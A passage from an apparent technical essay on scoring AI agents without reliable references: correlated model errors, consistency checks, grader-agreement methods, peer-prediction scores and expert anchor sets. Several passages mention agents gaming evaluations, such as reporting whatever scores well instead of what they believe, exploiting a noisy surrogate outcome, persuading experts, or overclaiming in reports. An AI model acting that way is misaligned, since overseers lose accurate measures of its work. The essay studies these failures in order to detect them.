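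Copying is harder to judge when the agent trades. An agent might bet whenever a careless bookmaker offers better odds than Pinnacle. If the evaluator also uses Pinnacle's odds as the reference, every bet has a positive gap because the agent used the same odds to choose it. The agent may make money, since bets chosen this way returned 3.6% in Networked's longer sample, but the evaluator can't confirm that from the gap. The evaluator needs either the outcomes or a reference the agent couldn't see, such as Pinnacle's odds several hours later.

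### Markets made by similar AI systems

A market price is a useful check on an agent partly because the people who set it have different information and make different mistakes. It is less useful if the other traders are AI systems much like the agent.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model trade on the answers to quiz questions. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula used earlier for correlated *KellyBench* runs, ten copies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.70, or 1.4. Between different models, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. These were small models answering questions about common misconceptions, where shared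 mistakes are especially likely, so the figures may not apply to current models forecasting real events.

Shared errors would bias the reference in the agent's favour. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that a contract worth $0.50 is worth $0.58, and buys it. Over the following week, other agents built on the same model make the same mistake. If their beliefs have a quarter of the influence on the price, it rises to $0.52. The agent then has a gap of two cents even though its edge is zero.

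Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence because their errors can be correlated. Alexander asked two commercial forecasting systems for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, which he found encouraging. If their errors had a correlation of 0.40, the two answers would provide only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. A human superforecaster's estimate of 5% to 10% was probably a more useful comparison.

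Adding AI traders to a market can make prices more accurate. In a simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. The models had accurate information about that value, so their agreement helped. But in the simulated asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), agents based on the same model tended to settle on the same wrong strategy, so their price predictions shared an error even though individual predictions varied.

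The effect on real markets is an open question, and it weakens the case for pooling old outcomes with recent ones, because a calibration test based on contracts from 2023 measures a market with different traders. An evaluator should test recent contracts separately, even though there are fewer of them, and be especially careful when the agent uses a popular model.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

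An average gap of two cents could come from an agent with a two-cent edge and an accurate reference, an agent with no edge and a reference that is two cents too high, or an agent with a four-cent edge and a reference that is two cents too low. The gap alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. A test of whether share prices are efficient also tests the economist's model of what the shares ought to return, so a surprising result may mean that the prices are inefficient or that the model is wrong. Angelini and De Angelis point out that event contracts reduce the problem, because each one soon pays a definite amount. Unfortunately, we use the reference gap to avoid waiting for those payouts.

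Once enough of the agent's contracts have settled, the evaluator can compare their payouts with the references:

| Average gap | Average payout compared with reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | About the same | The agent has an edge |
| Positive | Lower | The reference flatters the agent |
| About zero | Higher | The agent has an edge that the reference misses |
| About zero | About the same | The agent has no edge |

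The evaluator would need more than 1,000 settled contracts to reliably tell the good agent from the one that the reference makes look better than it is. After 1,000, the average difference between payouts and references still has a standard error of 1.6 cents.

Until then, the evaluator can report how large a bias would erase the agent's edge, alongside the largest bias consistent with past outcomes. For the contract agent, a bias of two cents would erase the edge. Suppose that 15,400 similar past contracts give an estimated bias of 0.3 cents, with a standard error of 0.4. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 1.1 cents, so an agent with a well-measured gap of two cents probably has an edge. If the gap were one cent, the same data would not settle whether the agent has an edge, however many contracts it had bought.

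## Scoring without a reliable reference

Some decisions, such as the subscription price rise, have no market price, and a forecast about 2040 won't resolve in time to help choose an agent. An evaluator can still check whether the agent's answers are consistent with each other, compare several graders, or pay experts to examine a small sample. These methods rely on different assumptions, and each would fail to catch a particular kind of bad agent.

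### Consistency checks

Suppose an agent gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing. If the agent trades at those prices, someone can sell it one contract that pays $1 if the bill passes and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for a total of $1.10. Exactly one contract pays out, so the agent loses $0.10 either way. The evaluator knows before the vote that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, but not which.

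Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids guaranteed losses if and only if it obeys the laws of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) turns this theorem into a score: the largest guaranteed profit from bets that add up to one contract. Here the best bet is half a contract on each side, which makes $0.05. An agent that scores zero passes every other test of coherence on the same answers.

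Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They wrote groups of logically related questions, put them to forecasters based on eight language models, and applied ten checks. For an event with stated probability *p* and a negation with stated probability *n*, their violation score is

*−2 × ln(√(p × (1 − n)) + √((1 − p) × n))*

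This is about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50. It is nearly six times as large for 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, because errors near 0% and 100% are more serious. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with more violations also tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Check | Rule | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions | Agent that always says 50% |
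|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Both events | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| All ten checks | – | 0.62 | 0.49 | Fails three |

The conditional check's result is weaker evidence than it looks because it is the best of ten on a small set of forecasters. Over all ten checks, consistency predicted the Brier score only slightly better than the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Those error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. Some of the relationship between consistency and accuracy probably exists because stronger models are better at both.

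An agent that answers 50% to every question fails the conditional check, because it gives 50% for two events happening together when the check requires 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If it instead treated every event as a separate coin toss and answered 25% for any two together, it would pass all ten checks without using any information about the world.

Consistency also stops being a useful measure once someone optimises for it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts did better on that check but did not reliably do better on the others or become more accurate. Simple checks may no longer separate good models from bad ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two such checks, one of which tests whether a model rates Bitcoin as no more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000.

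### Consistency over time and in spending

The same idea applies to how an agent changes its mind. An agent that is at 80% and can predict that more thought will take it to 85% should say 85% now. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore fit the line

*change in belief = a + M × starting belief*

For a rational agent, *M* is zero. A positive *M* means that high starting beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, relative to each other. *M* was positive in 51 of 54 tests in which models reasoned step by step. In forecasting, values further from zero went with worse Brier scores, but the researchers could not show this when models predicted which scientific papers a conference would accept. An agent that never changes its beliefs, whatever the evidence, also has an *M* of zero.

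For agents that spend money, Andrews describes a test from economics. Suppose an agent has $100 a week for adverts and stock:

| | Advert price | Stock price | Adverts bought | Stock bought | Cost of the other week's purchases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 20 | 40 | $80 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 40 | 20 | $80 |

Each week, the agent could have bought the other week's combination and had $20 left over, but it chose not to. No fixed set of preferences explains both choices. The evaluator would have to shrink the budgets by 20% to remove the contradiction, so the agent's consistency index is 0.8 out of 1. The test assumes the business needed the same things in both weeks. An agent that spent everything on adverts every week would score 1, even if the adverts never brought in a customer.

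### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With several graders, the evaluator can sometimes work out how accurate each one is without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose graders A, B and C mark the same decisions as good or bad. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that each grader is as likely to misjudge a good decision as a bad one.

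Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*,

*agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)*

Let *x* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a grader who guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and define *y* and *z* in the same way for B and C. The equation becomes

*2 × agreement − 1 = x × y*

The three agreement rates give *xy* = 0.48, *xz* = 0.32 and *yz* = 0.24, so

*x² = (xy × xz) / yz = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64*

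This makes *x* 0.8, *y* 0.6 and *z* 0.4, so the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the evaluator must also assume the graders are better than chance.

Real graders are often stricter than they are lenient, or the reverse. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that allows for this, originally for errors in patient records:

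1. Guess the right answer for each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each grader makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, which gives more weight to graders who appear accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This method also assumes independent errors. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that, under this assumption, a related method's estimates approach the true accuracies as the number of cases grows.

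Two graders can be enough to estimate error rates without a reliable reference if both mark two groups of cases with different shares of good decisions. Hui and Walter showed this for medical tests in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*. Each group yields three independent figures, because there are four possible pairs of marks and their shares add up to 100%. The six figures match six unknowns: two error rates per grader and the share of good decisions in each group.

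*Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* applied the approach to two Covid tests in three groups of people. That gives nine figures for seven unknowns, so two more terms can be estimated for errors the two tests share.

The approach requires each grader to have the same error rates in every group. An evaluator might use one group from a strong agent and another from a weak one, but the strong agent's mistakes could be harder to spot. The calculation would then give wrong accuracies for both graders.

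### What shared errors do to the estimates

Suppose graders A and B tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of one third between their errors. Their true accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they now agree on 82% of cases instead of 74%. The same algebra then gives estimated accuracies of 96% for A, 85% for B and 67% for C, which overestimates the two graders with shared errors and underestimates the independent one.

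In the extreme case, A and B are copies of the same model. They always agree, so their estimated accuracy is 100%, however bad they are. If the copies are right 70% of the time and C is right 90% of the time, C agrees with them on 66% of cases and gets an estimated accuracy of 66%, which ranks the best grader last.

Language models make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had already labelled. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

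The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene method closed at most 11% of such gaps between actual and estimated accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

These figures may overstate the problem for clearer tasks. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found something similar. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed every individual judge. The error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so an evaluator adding one more judge should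 choose a different model family over a new prompt for the same model.

With four graders, an evaluator can check for shared errors by solving the equations for every group of three and comparing the results. In the experiments in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020), the results agreed when error correlations were small and conflicted when the correlations were large. An impossible result, such as an accuracy above 100%, is also a warning sign of shared errors.

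These tests miss an error that all the graders share equally. Suppose four graders have learned the same theory of what makes a good decision, and the theory is right 75% of the time. Each grader independently applies it correctly in 90% of cases. A grader is right when both the theory and its application are right, or when both are wrong, so its accuracy is

*0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70%*

Any three of the graders will still give estimated accuracies of 90%, because the graders' marks follow exactly the same pattern as those of four independent graders who really are 90% accurate. Collecting more marks would not help distinguish the two cases.

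### Scores that depend on peers

An agent rewarded for its score may report whatever scores well instead of what it believes. Proper scoring rules remove this incentive when outcomes are known, and peer-based scores are meant to do the same when outcomes are unknown.

Drazen Prelec proposed one such method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Participants answer a question and also predict how the others will answer. An answer earns

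*ln(share who gave it / share that participants predicted)*

Suppose 40% of agents say that a company will fail, but on average they predicted that only 25% would say so. That answer earns ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47, while the opposite answer earns ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each participant expects their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly earns the highest expected score if there are many participants, they start from the same background beliefs, and each expects the others to be honest.

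*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related method to evaluate language models. It scores one model's answer by how much that answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer. The paper presents the method as resistant to deception, but shared errors are still a problem, because if two models have the same misconception, one model's wrong answer is very useful for predicting the other's.

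*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) takes a different approach and scores forecasts against a noisy stand-in for the outcome. If the stand-in is wrong with probability *e* in either direction, the corrected score is

*((1 − e) × Brier score against the stand-in − e × Brier score against its opposite) / (1 − 2e)*

For example, suppose an agent gives an event a 70% chance, and the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time. The corrected score is −0.043 if the stand-in shows that the event happened and 0.623 if it shows that it didn't. If the event did happen, the corrected score averages 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623, or 0.09, the same as the ordinary Brier score. The correction removes the bias but makes individual scores noisier.

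The method requires the right value of *e* and an agent whose errors are unrelated to those of the stand-in. An agent that ignores the event and predicts the stand-in with complete confidence gets a corrected score of −0.33, even though its true Brier score is 0.20. That is better than the average of zero that a perfect forecaster of the event would get. Related errors are a serious risk when the stand-in comes from other agents' reports, as it does when no outside signal exists. *Replication Markets* (2020), which used the method to score forecasts about whether scientific findings would replicate, acknowledges that without outcomes it could not establish whether it had found the best experts.

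Reciprocal scoring is designed for very long-run forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to be skilled and honest does best by giving their own best estimate of the truth. Independent groups are harder to form with AI agents, because copies of the same model can give matching answers without communicating.

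Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium. If everyone in both groups always says 50%, nobody can improve their reciprocal score by saying anything else. Even a score that encourages honesty may measure skill poorly. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) treats these as separate properties, and an evaluator who wants to rank agents needs a score that measures skill.

### Expert rubrics and model judges

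Experts can assess how an agent reached a decision, using a rubric like the one in *KellyBench* for football betting. This can reveal careless staking or a faulty backtest before any bet settles. But this method relies on good practice leading to good decisions, so an agent that takes every recommended step with the wrong facts would still pass.

Language models can apply a rubric to thousands of decisions at low cost, provided the evaluator first validates them as judges. Checking whether two judges give the same marks is a useful start. Statisticians often report this as kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

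*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Two judges who each pass 90% of decisions would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

Ren and Ahn used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge their business-analysis agent. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.63 when they labelled the outcome of whole sessions directly. It was 0.81 when they answered narrow factual questions and a fixed rule turned the answers into a label. Ren and Ahn dropped any question with a kappa below 0.60. One dropped question was whether the agent had overclaimed, which Opus reported 53 times and Sonnet 15 times, for a kappa of 0.21.

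Judges can agree and still be wrong. To save money, Ren and Ahn at first showed the judges only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. Twenty reports scored 0.92 on average when judged from these extracts and 0.79 when judged in full. Reading them in full also cut the share that passed a check for internal contradictions from about 90% to 5%. Two judges reading the same extracts could have agreed perfectly and missed nearly all the contradictions.

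Validation therefore also requires a comparison with something more reliable, such as experts who have read everything. He and colleagues compared their GPT-4o judge with two people and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. But the two people rated only 20 and 18 problems, too few to show whether the judge was biased on particular kinds of question. The comparison should also include agents of similar quality, since the judge in *GAUGE* could detect large failures but often misranked such agents.

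### Combining a small anchor set with many cheap scores

An evaluator can use expert reviews to correct a biased judge, even if the experts can review only a few decisions. The procedure is:

1. Have the judge score all of the agent's decisions.
2. Choose some of the decisions at random as an anchor set, and have experts establish their true value.
3. Calculate how far the judge's scores are from the experts' on the anchor set, on average.
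4. Subtract this difference from the judge's average over all decisions.

As a formula,

*estimate = average judge score on all cases − average of (judge score − expert score) on the anchor set*

Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 decisions. In an anchor set of 100, it approves 82 and the experts approve 71. The judge's approval rate there is 11 percentage points too high, so we subtract 11 points from 80% and estimate that experts would approve 69% of the 10,000 decisions.

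Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased however often the judge makes mistakes, as long as the anchor cases are representative. A bad judge only makes it less precise. When the judge scores a separate, larger set of cases, the standard error is

*√(variance of judge scores / number of judged cases + variance of (judge score − expert score) / number of anchor cases)*

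When the judge has scored very many cases, the first term is close to zero. If expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, then 100 expert reviews alone give a standard error of 0.5 / √100, or 0.05. If the differences between judge and expert have a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.2 / √100, or 0.02. Matching that precision without the judge would take 625 expert reviews.

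For pass/fail scores, the difference between the judge's and the experts' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 when they disagree on only about 4% of cases. If they disagree on 20%, the standard deviation is about 0.45 and the standard error is 0.045, hardly better than with no judge.

The evaluator can lower the standard error somewhat by giving the judge's scores less weight, as with the control variates used in poker. If half the decisions are good and the judge errs equally often in both directions, a weight of 0.6 reduces the standard error to 0.04.

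Kohli cites a more general limit, proved by Dorner and colleagues. If the judge is no more capable than the agent it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the expert reviews needed by more than half. At best, 100 reviews would give as precise an estimate as 200, with a standard error of about 0.035. The limit matters most for the strongest agents, because no better model is available to judge them.

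An anchor has to show a decision's value with most of the luck removed. The contract agent's settled contracts would make a poor anchor set, because luck in the payouts would leave a standard error of about five cents on the average of 100 contracts. For the subscription price, an anchor could be a year-long randomised experiment.

The evaluator must also choose the anchor cases at random. If experts review only decisions that customers complained about, the correction may be wrong for the others. The evaluator needs new anchor cases when the agent changes, because the judge's bias may be different for the new version. No correction can remove the experts' own errors, so an agent that persuades the experts would still pass.

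### Conditional forecasts and what remains impossible

For some questions, nobody can establish the true answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses whether AI systems that match top human forecasters on ordinary questions can also answer conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If the Democrats lose, the forecast never resolves.

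About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

A conditional forecast that does resolve may still not show a decision-maker what effect a choice would have. For example, a weak economy could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a forecaster could correctly predict a bad economy following a Democratic victory even if the victory did nothing to cause it. Similarly, an agent might raise prices only when demand is strong, so its sales afterward wouldn't show the effect of the higher prices.

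One proposal is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in who wins. Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast in practice but not for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The forecasts could be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

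The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times to measure the change's actual effect. The results will be informative about real forecasts only if the difference in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions is similar in the game and in the world, which is plausible but untested.

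Without such replays, consistency checks may not show which of two agents forecasts better. Suppose both give the Democrats a 50% chance of winning. The first gives a recession a 30% chance if they win and a 20% chance if they lose, while the second gives it 20% if they win and 30% if they lose. Both agents put the overall chance of a recession at 25% and pass every consistency check. A panel of graders might prefer the first, but only because they share its theory of the economy.

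If two agents forecast the probability of a recession under each party before an election, only their forecasts for the winning party can be checked. Even then, whether a recession occurs is weak evidence about whether 20% or 30% was right. To choose between the agents, the evaluator needs related cases with known answers, or an assumption about errors, such as that agents that do well on questions that resolve also do well on those that don't. Without either, the evaluator can't distinguish a coherent agent that is wrong from one that is right, however many questions they answer.
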